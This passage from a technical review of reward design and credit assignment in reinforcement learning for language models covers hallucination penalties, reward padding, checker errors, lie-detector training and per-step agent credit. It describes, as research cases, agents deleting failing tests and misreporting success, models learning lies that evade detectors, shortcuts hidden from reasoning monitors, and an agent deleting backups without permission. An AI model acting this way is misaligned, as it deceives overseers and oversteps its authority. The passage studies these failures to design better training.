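In GRPO, every weight equals the response's advantage, whose square averages one. Since the average correlation is at least zero, the variance is at least $T\sigma^2$. In BALTO, the worst case is that all the pushes line up, which makes the bracket $(\sum_t|w_t|)^2$. The false tokens contribute $N^-$ to that sum and the supported tokens another $N^-$, so the variance is at most $4(N^-)^2\sigma^2$. Averaging over answers, BALTO is less noisy whenever

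$$4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]<T.$$

The example meets the condition, since 4 × 25 = 100 is less than 200. With eight false tokens, the left side would be 256 and the proof would no longer apply, although BALTO might still be less noisy. An answer with a low error rate can still fail the condition, because the left side grows with the square of the number of false tokens. If exactly 2.77% of the tokens in every answer were false, answers longer than about 325 tokens would fail.

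The theorem covers raw sums, before clipping and division by length. If the pushes in the example were uncorrelated, BALTO's raw variance would be about 36 times smaller than GRPO's, but only 2.75 times smaller after dividing BALTO's sum by 55 tokens and GRPO's by 200. After that division, the worst-case bound would not guarantee any reduction. The theorem also leaves out the variance between answers with different labels or rewards. Li, Guo and colleagues describe it as formal motivation rather than a tight guarantee for the optimiser they ran.

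According to a companion theorem, GRPO's penalty for a rare failure grows without limit as the model's failure rate approaches zero. This holds for an idealised average over all possible answers, but in a group of eight answers the penalty cannot exceed 2.65.

### How BALTO compares with other methods

The experiments used three datasets that require the model to answer from supplied text. ConFiQA supplies passages that conflict with common knowledge, RAGTruth mixes several kinds of task, and FinLLM-Eval contains the financial questions. Li, Guo and colleagues compared BALTO with GRPO under two rewards. One gives a pass to an answer with no hallucination, and the other is the share of claims that are correct.

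They also compared it with FSPO, which Li and Ng (2025) developed for reasoning models in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. FSPO computes one advantage for the whole response and reverses its sign for any sentence whose own label conflicts with it. A supported sentence in an answer with an advantage of −0.4 therefore gets +0.4, so the label can change the sign of the advantage but not its size, which still comes from the score for the whole response.

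Each cell below shows the percentage of answers without a hallucination (left) and the percentage with at least as many claims as the starting model's answer (right). All results are for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
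| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

BALTO had the fewest hallucinations on every dataset, though on FinLLM-Eval it led graded GRPO by less than a point. Training on corrected answers helped much less on that dataset, where supervised fine-tuning reached 48.1% and DPO 41.4%.

Li, Guo and colleagues multiply the two percentages into a single score, and BALTO scores highest among the trained models on all three datasets, with both Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. But the untrained Qwen3-4B scores higher still on two of them, with 57.1 against BALTO's 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. This is partly because the measure counts all claims, true or false, so an answer that drops only one false claim is scored as less informative. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared whole answers on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. In 11 of 12 match-ups, the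 rival method won less than half the time against BALTO.

The best evidence for locating errors precisely comes from a variant of BALTO that penalised the whole false claim instead of the smallest wrong span. With this change, the share of hallucination-free answers on FinLLM-Eval fell from 92.5% to 82.4%, and the share that kept as many claims fell from 57.9% to 46.8%. Marking the exact span added only about 1% to the time per training step, because the evaluator had already identified what was wrong with the claim.

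### Short answers and padded ones

A model rewarded for avoiding errors can earn that reward by saying less. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors only 36% of the time. A penalty on the whole response therefore makes long answers less likely, whatever else they contain. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that brief, uninformative answers were a common failure in its experiments. In the table above, pass-or-fail GRPO kept the fewest claims on all three datasets.

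Smaller units do not remove this incentive. When BALTO was trained with only the −1 on false tokens and no credit for true ones, the share of its FinLLM-Eval answers that kept as many claims fell to 36.1%, lower than for pass-or-fail GRPO. Making a wrong figure less likely makes everything else the model might write at that point more likely, including a vague phrase or the end of the answer.

Rewarding every true claim causes the opposite problem. In the 200-token example, a fixed +1 for each supported token would total +50, against −5 for the errors. When Li, Guo and colleagues tried this on FinLLM-Eval, 77.4% of answers kept as many claims but only 49.6% were free of hallucinations.

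Scoring an answer by its share of true claims also encourages padding. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten safe, true claims cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting either mistake. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model, calls this "Redundancy-Induced Dilution". Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, give an example from early in their work. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

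They then tested several rewards on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
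| Share, plus credit for more supported claims | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Share, plus credit for beating a reference answer | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The model in the third row scores best on both factual measures, accuracy and detail, so a team that tracked only those would have chosen the wrong model. It has the lowest win rate because it added true statements that had little to do with the question.

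In *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid dilution by counting errors instead of measuring their share of all claims. Their factual reward is $e^{-\eta\min(n,\gamma)}$, where $n$ is the number of wrong claims, $\eta$ sets how fast the reward falls and $\gamma$ caps the count. Extra true claims don't change this reward. To prevent short answers, they add a second reward for making at least as many claims as the original model. Without this second reward, answers lost 1.1 to 1.5 claims on average, and accuracy was slightly lower.

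*Baichuan-M3* describes a more elaborate defence, which merges claims with nearly the same meaning and gives more weight to claims close in meaning to a sentence of the answer. It also keeps the factual penalty near zero until the answer does well on the medical task, so that the model does not learn to be cautious before it can do the task.

### When a coarse factual reward does better

A finer score is not always better. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They compared this reward with VeriScore, which extracts the claims from a response and scores the share that the evidence supports. Both rewards gave one score per response.

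In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore. The AlpacaEval win rate, a measure of general quality, fell from 54.7% to only 53.9% with the all-or-nothing reward but to 42.2% with VeriScore, as the VeriScore model drifted towards superficial, trivially true statements. On a set of biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had learned to leave out mostly claims it would have got wrong.

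This result depended on a sufficiently strong KL penalty. The all-or-nothing reward also produced very short answers and a lower win rate when the penalty's weight was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003.

Other comparisons favour the graded reward. Yin, Hu and colleagues found their error count more effective than a pass-or-fail reward, and graded GRPO had the better combined score in five of the six settings that Li, Guo and colleagues tested. The tasks may explain the disagreement. In both studies the model answers from supplied documents, which limits how many safe but irrelevant facts it can add. Open-ended writing has almost no such limit, so a score that gives partial credit is easier to exploit. The two rewards of Chen, Asai and colleagues also differ in more than how finely they grade, since VeriScore requires evidence for a claim while their own reward requires only the absence of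 a contradiction. They also tried scoring the share of claims without a contradiction, and the model exploited that too, with true but less relevant statements.

None of this is an argument against how BALTO assigns credit. A team could keep a coarse verdict on the whole answer and still apply the penalty to the incorrect words.

### True steps that add nothing

Reasoning models can reach a correct final answer through unsupported steps. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied this in small models that answer questions about a passage. On news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave a supported answer 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning texts were free of unsupported sentences. Training with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, made the answers more faithful to the passage but the reasoning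 less faithful.

To test whether unsupported reasoning steps matter when the final answer is correct, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on those steps. The tested model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of them. This is a worst-case figure, since the researchers kept the most error-prone of five candidate questions each time.

The obvious remedy is to score each step. When the final answer is right, one method gives each sentence +1 if a checking model finds that the passage supports it and −1 if not. When the final answer is wrong, every token gets −1. The model learned to write true sentences that contributed nothing, because restating the passage earned +1 whenever the final answer was right.

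Nie and colleagues therefore added a penalty for sentences that bring no new information. For each supported sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the reward falls by 0.2 for every sentence matched to that earlier one so far, including the current sentence. Successive restatements of the same sentence earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then nothing. Because the program counts matches to a single earlier sentence instead of adding up all similar ones, it spares long arguments that stay on one subject. The penalty only catches restatement, so a sentence that is new, true and irrelevant still earns the full +1.

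They also added a penalty for repeated phrases and a form of resampling. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model goes back to just before that sentence and writes a new continuation. The two versions share an opening, so the difference between their scores comes from the text that follows it.

The full method raised the share of supported answers, averaged over five datasets, from 66.2% to 79.8%, and most of that gain came from resampling. Without resampling the share was only 67.2%, whereas without the penalty for empty steps it was 77.9%. Ordinary GRPO, which rewards the final answer, reached 77.3%. The sentence scores and penalties alone therefore did worse than GRPO on this measure, but they produced more correct answers, with an accuracy score of 54.3 against 38.7.

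### Rewarding the repair

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead leave the original answer unpunished and reward the model for correcting it. Their method relies on probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. These activations can show that a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, marked the claims in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, and judged whether each was true. One probe learned to find the claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model receives it in a separate context and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, grade the retractions and corrections. Training multiplies each grade by the original Gemma model's scores for readability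 and staying on topic.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Ten of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted, 35 from inserting repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the text, and 13 from the repairs themselves. The 58% figure also depends on drawing 32 candidate repairs per claim and using the probes to pick the best. Without the probes, deploying the trained model would give only the ten-point reduction.

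The method avoided the usual side effects. Without inserted repairs, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini rated its answers better 50.9% of the time. Grading with probes cost about $3,818 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search.

A model trained against a probe could learn to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects the fault. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations depend on the text but not on the trained model's weights. They saw no sign of evasion, though they caution that heavier optimisation might produce it.

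### When the checker is wrong

All of these methods rely on an automatic checker, and the effect of its mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a checker passes a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and fails a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, both at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that this multiplies the learning signal by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. If the checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, the signal keeps its direction but shrinks to 70% of its size, which slows training.

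Patterned mistakes are worse, because if a checker reliably accepts some kind of false answer, training makes that kind more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how the average reward can then rise while real correctness falls. The medical training system in *Baichuan-M3* could make such mistakes because it saves time by reusing earlier verdicts for claims that look equivalent, and it can treat two claims with slightly different drug doses as the same. The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues may also have this problem, since a false claim passes if none of the retrieved pages contradicts it.

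Li, Guo and colleagues had people check BALTO's evaluator on 90 samples. It caught 92.4% of the false claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it flagged were false. Nearly one in five penalties therefore fell on a claim that the document supported. The probe that flags false claims in Prasad and colleagues' system was right 85% of the time and caught 56% of the false claims. In that system, the model can keep a claim that was flagged by mistake. BALTO's direct penalty does not allow this.

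To test which labelling errors do more harm, Li, Guo and colleagues corrupted BALTO's labels on FinLLM-Eval. Ignoring 20% of the false tokens lowered the share of hallucination-free answers from 92.5% to 87.5%, while marking 20% of the supported tokens as false lowered it to 76.5%. They conclude that false alarms are more damaging than misses, but the two changes did not add equal amounts of noise. In the 200-token example, the first change spares one false token, while the second penalises ten supported ones. Two thirds of all penalties then fall on supported tokens, which makes the evaluator far noisier than the one the researchers actually used.

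The choice of checker also affects how far one can trust the results. BALTO used the same evaluator for the training signal and the final hallucination scores, and Prasad and colleagues used Gemini for both. A model that had learned to make errors that the evaluator misses would look more truthful than it was. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with one checker and tested with another, which makes their figures more convincing.

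Even an accurate claim checker can miss an omission, because an omission leaves no wrong token to penalise. Yin, Hu and colleagues found that 55% of the errors remaining after training were omissions of dates that the documents supplied.

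## Penalising deception and shortcuts that have no single location

Deception, like an omitted date, may leave no wrong token to penalise. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails 2 of its 40 tests. The agent deletes both tests and writes: "I changed two files. Every test in the suite now passes." Both sentences are true, but the developer will believe the program works.

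Unlike the ocean answer, with its "12.5", this reply contains no single error to penalise. Penalising the claim that every test passes would also discourage the agent from making it after a real repair, when it is honest and useful. The claim is misleading here because of the deletion, which may have happened thousands of tokens earlier in the trajectory. Misleading framing is just as hard to mark. If the agent had written that it "streamlined the test suite", a checker would have to judge the impression those words leave on a reader.

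Sometimes a model's account doesn't match what it did, and a checker can compare the two. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, forum user peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. A grader had marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's own account made these look like false alarms. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference materially changed what the solution did. peralice describes the results as very tentative. A team that finds such a mismatch still has to decide whether to penalise the description, which encourages accurate reporting, or the code, which encourages a different solution.

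A score for the whole reply avoids this decision and can even correct an omission. If some sampled replies mention the deleted tests, the grader can score those replies higher, and training then makes the admission more likely. The difficulty is that the grader has to know about the deletion.

### One lie label per response

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when the grader catches only some lies. Its dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with a set of facts, a question about them, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's internal log records that it recommended age-inappropriate content to minors, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive response denies it and adds that usage rose by 12%, which is true. The lie label applies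 to this true figure as well as to the denial.

A response counts as deceptive only if the context directly contradicts it. The agent's report on its 40 tests would therefore count as truthful. The truthful response about the app also meets this standard, although it promises an investigation and fixes that none of the listed facts mention. The experiment covers outright lies, which are the easiest kind to label.

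Cundy and Gleave imagine a company with two groups of raters. Cheap raters miss lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive raters recognise lies and reject them. A lie detector is used to choose which responses go to the expensive raters. The detector is a probe on the model's activations at the last token of a response, trained on 5% of the examples. The model earns a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, so it earns the most by lying without getting caught.

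The researchers converted these rewards into simulated preferences, in which the rater picks the truthful response with probability $\sigma(R_{\text{truth}}-R_{\text{lie}})$. The rater therefore prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The same formula gives 12% for a detected lie, though the paper gives 5%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting pairs, either directly with DPO or with GRPO and a reward model fitted to the pairs.

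With GRPO, the trained model's deception rate depended sharply on the share of lies the detector caught. Lies made up 8% of the model's answers when the detector caught 95% of them, and 93% when it caught 57%. The shift came at a detection rate of around 70%, below which deception rates exceeded 85%. DPO models had deception rates under 25% at realistic detection rates, and these rose only gradually as the detector got worse.

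The switch comes much earlier than the average rewards would suggest. If the detector catches a share $q$ of lies and the model cannot tell which, a lie earns on average

$$2(1-q)-q=2-3q,$$

which beats the truth's reward of 1 only when $q$ is below one third. At a detection rate of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1. The GRPO models must therefore have learned which lies escape, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that nearly all of their answers got past the detector used in training.

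They attribute the difference between the algorithms to exploration. GRPO samples answers in groups of eight, which gives the model direct feedback on which ones succeed. DPO trains on one fixed pair per question, so the model can learn how often raters prefer lies but has much more trouble learning which lies work. DPO's low deception rates are less impressive compared with the original model's 22%, which came mostly from examples where the context told the model to lie or the lie was trivial.

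A strong KL penalty also kept GRPO models honest, because it held them close to a reference model that rarely lied. At a detection rate of about 68%, models with a penalty weight below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90% of the time, while higher weights reduced deception towards zero. At a detection rate of 91%, the weight mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such strong penalties are practical for the largest models, since developers now train reasoning models with increasingly low weights.

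When the reward model was made more accurate by training it on the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences, GRPO needed a detection rate about 15 points higher to produce honest models. A more accurate reward also carries more accurate information about what the detector misses.

Every run used one label per response, so the study cannot show that finer lie labels would help. Labelling only the denial would avoid penalising the true 12% figure, but it might give the model more precise feedback on which words trigger the detector.

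False alarms did little harm in the main design, because an expensive rater would clear any truthful response the detector flagged. Cundy and Gleave also tried penalising every flagged response automatically. With 60,000 lies, a detection rate of 80% and false alarms on 1% of truthful responses, automatic penalties would save 48,600 expensive reviews. In preliminary runs, most answers were honest at detection rates between 80% and 90%. Above 90%, lying became more common again, apparently because a detector sensitive enough to catch nearly every lie also flags many truthful answers.

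Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90%, methods that explore less, a strong KL penalty, and a separate monitor not used for labelling. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a follow-up from FAR.AI, where both work, uses a more realistic coding task in which models learn to cheat without being directly rewarded for deception. There too, some models trained against a detector end up honest, while others learn to hide what they do.

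### When an unchecked answer pays more

Rewards can teach a model to mislead even when the checker never makes a mistake. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that judges whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the answer. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because a program that passes some tests may still have a bug elsewhere. The model uses the same word when it is honest about a working program and when it is bluffing about a broken one, so the token alone doesn't show whether the model is bluffing.

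The reward pays $b$ for "correct" without checking it, and $r$ for "buggy" with a valid failing input. On a buggy program, the bluff always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ only if the failing input works, which happens with probability $p$. In a group of $n$ answers with $k$ bluffs, subtracting the group mean gives expected advantages of

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b).$$

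Training therefore favours honest attempts only when $pr/b>1$. If the model finds a valid input 70% of the time and the reward for a bluff is 1, the reward for a confirmed bug must be more than 1.43.

The working programs in the training set complicate this. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training that makes it more likely there also makes it more likely on broken programs. Bottman and Oblomkov derive an approximate condition for one training step to make the model more honest about broken programs,

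$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate of honest attempts, weighted towards programs for which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from working programs. This pull weakens as the model comes to give the right verdict on them consistently.

They tested the simpler rule, $pr/b>1$, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on code, school maths and logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts. They measured $p$ before reinforcement learning. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible, but some came close during training. At a ratio of 1.25, both code models almost stopped reporting bugs and were still recovering when training ended, as expected while $\kappa$ is large.

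Increasing the reward for honest reports eventually does harm too. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised working programs about as often as before training, 79% and 78% of the time. At a ratio of 3, they caught 93% and 87% of the bugs but called only 45% and 52% of working programs correct. Leaving working programs out of training was worse. One model reported 92% of bugs after 10 steps, but by step 30 it no longer called any working program correct. A team that measured only the share of bugs caught would have missed both failures.

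Below a ratio of 1, a run could still end honestly if the model improved quickly enough at finding valid evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the starting model's success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's rose as the attempts improved. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, all four lottery runs collapsed. In four runs with the checker, the share of honest verdicts first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate in these runs had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to lift the ratio above 1.

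Training made the lies more likely to succeed in Cundy and Gleave's experiment and the honest attempts more likely to succeed here. The average payoffs at the start would not have predicted the outcome in either case.

Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose a schedule that gives a large reward for honest verdicts at first and reduces it once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, they first trained a model with a reward for proven answers only, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92. In three runs, the prepared model never fell below 67% honest verdicts. Without the preparation, the model fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to at most 47% by the end.

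The same arithmetic applies to rewards for admitting ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" only when $\lambda<p/(1-p)$. For the maths model, which was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, the limit is about 2.3. In runs with a penalty well above this, the model stopped answering questions it could often solve and falsely claimed not to know.

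These thresholds hold for GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The division does not change the direction of the update when rewards are right-or-wrong, but a group here can contain three reward values, $b$, $r$ and 0. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that on one of their models the division would lower the threshold to $r=b$. A team would have to work out the threshold for the version of GRPO it runs.

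They also checked whether the collapsed models could still tell the cases apart. Before training, they fitted a probe to detect whether a statement follows from the facts. In ten collapsed models, the unchanged probe still ranked a statement that follows above one that does not in 92% to 99% of random pairs. The researchers call the behaviour bluffing because the models gave false answers while their activations still separated true from false.

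With its original cutoff, however, the probe classed 55% to 98% of the statements that do not follow as ones that do. The scores had moved past the cutoff but kept their order. Cundy and Gleave saw something similar in a deceptive GRPO model, whose lies mostly scored below the detector's cutoff but often well above truthful answers. A lower cutoff would have caught many of these lies but raised more false alarms. Teams that keep using a detector after training should therefore recheck its cutoff on the trained model.

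### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

A penalty can also apply to text that the developers never meant to train. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in a run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model writes this reasoning before its answer, and developers read it to find out how the model reached its solution.

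The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

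If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the model took more shortcuts. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty was the cause, although this compares only two runs.

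An example with invented rewards shows why this happens. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and a grader subtracts 0.8 when the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning then earns 0.2, while an unmentioned one still earns 1, so training favours the unmentioned shortcut over both the mentioned one and honest work. Without the penalty, the shortcut would still earn more than honest work, but developers could read about it in the reasoning and fix the reward.

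Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not fully solve the problem, because a penalty based only on the final output can still make the reasoning less informative (*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*). One cause is that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning as well. The other cause is credit assignment, since harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely and training reinforces the reasoning that came before a well-scored answer. Standard GRPO does this directly by copying the answer's advantage to every reasoning token.

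The paper proposes a remedy for each cause. Developers can use separate models for the reasoning and the answer, or they can remove the part of the update that reinforces reasoning when it leads to a harmless-looking answer. Under the second remedy, however, the penalty acts only on what the model writes after its reasoning. If a coding agent decides in its reasoning to delete two failing tests, the penalty no longer directly discourages that decision.

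Before training, a team should check which text the grader is given and which tokens its score affects. It can test the first by swapping the reasoning while keeping the answer fixed, to see whether the penalty changes. It can test the second by printing the advantage that each part of the reward gives to each token in a few sample responses. During training, the team needs to look for shortcuts in the solutions themselves and track how many the reasoning leaves out, because the number of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning falls whether the model stops taking them or only stops writing about them.

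## Assigning credit to the individual steps of an agent

A coding agent can delete two failing tests in one action of a trajectory that may contain dozens of others. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, agents typically take between 10 and more than 100 turns on a task, where a turn is one model output followed by the environment's reply. Agents in one software-repair setup averaged about 64 turns. GRPO gives every turn in a trajectory the same score, so training reinforces harmful actions, such as deleting tests, in successful trajectories and penalises useful actions in failed ones.

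Suppose an agent has to run a data job on a server whose disk is full. Training samples eight rollouts of 20 turns each, and four succeed. In one of the successful rollouts, the agent frees space at turn 3 by deleting a colleague's backups without permission. The checker gives 1 if the job ran and 0 otherwise. The table shows the advantages under three designs.

| Design | Deletion at turn 3 | Other 19 turns of that rollout | Turns in the other three successes | Turns in the four failures |
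|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Penalty of 2 on the trajectory's reward | −1.89 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 2 on the advantage at turn 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

With the task reward alone, training makes the deletion more likely. The trajectory-wide penalty lowers that rollout's reward to −1, which changes the group's mean to 0.25 and its standard deviation to 0.66. The penalty reverses the credit for the deletion, but also for 19 turns with nothing wrong in them. Over enough rollouts the effects on those turns would cancel out, as they do whenever one score is copied to every turn, but long rollouts take a lot of compute and the deletion may be rare.

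The penalty at turn 3 avoids this if it is large enough. If all eight rollouts face the same choice at turn 3, the seven that delete nothing have an average advantage of −0.14. A penalty of 1 would lower the deletion's advantage to 0, which is still above that average, so training would continue to encourage the deletion. The penalty therefore has to exceed about 1.14. Turns 1 and 2 keep their advantage of +1, even if they set up the deletion, unless training counts later penalties against earlier actions.

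### Estimating what a step contributed

*From Reasoning to Agentic* sorts methods by the size of the unit and by technique, and also assesses how good the evidence for a step's credit is. The best evidence comes from returning to the same state, trying another action and comparing the average results. For an agent, this means restoring the environment as well as the text, because feeding the transcript back into the model does not restore deleted backups.

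Another option, which takes less compute, is to compare actions that different rollouts happened to take from matching states. The comparison is valid only if no hidden factor influenced both the choice of action and the result. The survey constructs a case in which a hidden condition determines the agent's action and every rollout succeeds. Those rollouts are consistent with the action either helping or hurting on average.

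Other methods predict a step's value with a critic, a judge model or a process reward model (a model trained to score intermediate steps). The survey treats these predictions as proxies until they are checked against actual continuations.

### Comparing actions from repeated states

All rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so comparing their final rewards is fair. After the first action, they diverge. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that some versions of GRPO still compare rewards across rollouts at the same step, such as step 5, when the rollouts may be in quite different situations.

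GiGPO, the method of *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), compares actions only when they follow the same observation. On a shopping site, several rollouts may reach the same page of results, and one rollout may return to it. A program collects all the actions taken from that page and compares the rewards that followed:

$$A_t=A^{\text{rollout}}+\omega\,\frac{G_t-\text{mean}(G)}{F}.$$

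The first term is the usual GRPO advantage. $G_t$ is the reward that came after the action, discounted for delay, and the mean is over the $G_t$ values of all actions from that observation. $F$ is either the standard deviation of those values or 1, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison. If an observation occurs only once, the extra term is zero. The method needs no critic or extra rollouts.

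In the deletion example, if all eight rollouts reach the same screen at turn 3, dividing by the standard deviation gives the deletion a further +1, so its total advantage is +2 when $\omega=1$. More precise credit for task success can therefore strengthen a harmful shortcut.

GiGPO works well in small worlds where states recur. The original experiments used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO completed 86.7% of the ALFWorld tasks and 65.0% of the WebShop tasks. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reran the ALFWorld comparison with GRPO on a model of that size and got 85.5% for GiGPO and 75.8% for GRPO.

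Rollouts can reach identical screens through different histories. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* reports that this can severely bias the advantages. The paper's method forms several groups for each step, according to how much history the rollouts share, and combines the resulting advantages. In the same rerun, this version reached 87.8%.

Larger environments may have hardly any repeated states. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, note that nearly every observation can be unique when an agent works on a command line. On questions about files from their own test set, Qwen3-14B answered 26.0% correctly without training and 24.0% after training with GiGPO. Their method instead groups commands with similar structure, and it reached 46.5%. Because it considers mainly the form of a command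 and much less the file paths, it could group deleting a temporary file with deleting a colleague's backups, which could be a safety problem.

### Measuring progress at each tool call

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each tool call without needing repeated states. The agents are trained on research questions that have a short known answer but take many searches to solve. After each tool call, a program records the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to the correct answer, given the transcript so far. A call that raises this probability gets positive credit, even if the agent later answers wrongly.

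Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small offset, and the next call earns

$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Halving the gap earns 0.69 whether the gap was large or small, while narrowing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits of all $T$ calls add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so an agent can't raise the total by adding redundant calls.

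A search often returns only links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. Tao and colleagues so give each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credit of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. For example, if a search leaves the gap unchanged, opening a page halves it, and later calls add nothing, the search gets 0.23 and the opening gets 0.28. This averaging removes the exact protection against padding. They multiply the averaged credit by 0.2 and add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Turns close to the end also receive a share of the final outcome.

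They trained two Qwen3 models with up to 60 tool calls per rollout. Averaged over four research benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% with TRACE and 29.5% with GRPO, and the larger model scored 38.1% and 32.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed collection of documents, the smaller model scored 32.4% when TRACE used the raw change in log-probability instead of the ratio, about halfway between GRPO's 30.0% and the full method's score. With the longest look-ahead they tried, the score fell to 28.9%. These were single training runs, so small differences mean little.

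TRACE's turn credit measures only progress towards a known answer, so it would not reflect the damage from deleting the backups. The deletion would earn credit if it brought that answer closer and roughly none if it made no difference.

### Letting the agent cite its useful turns

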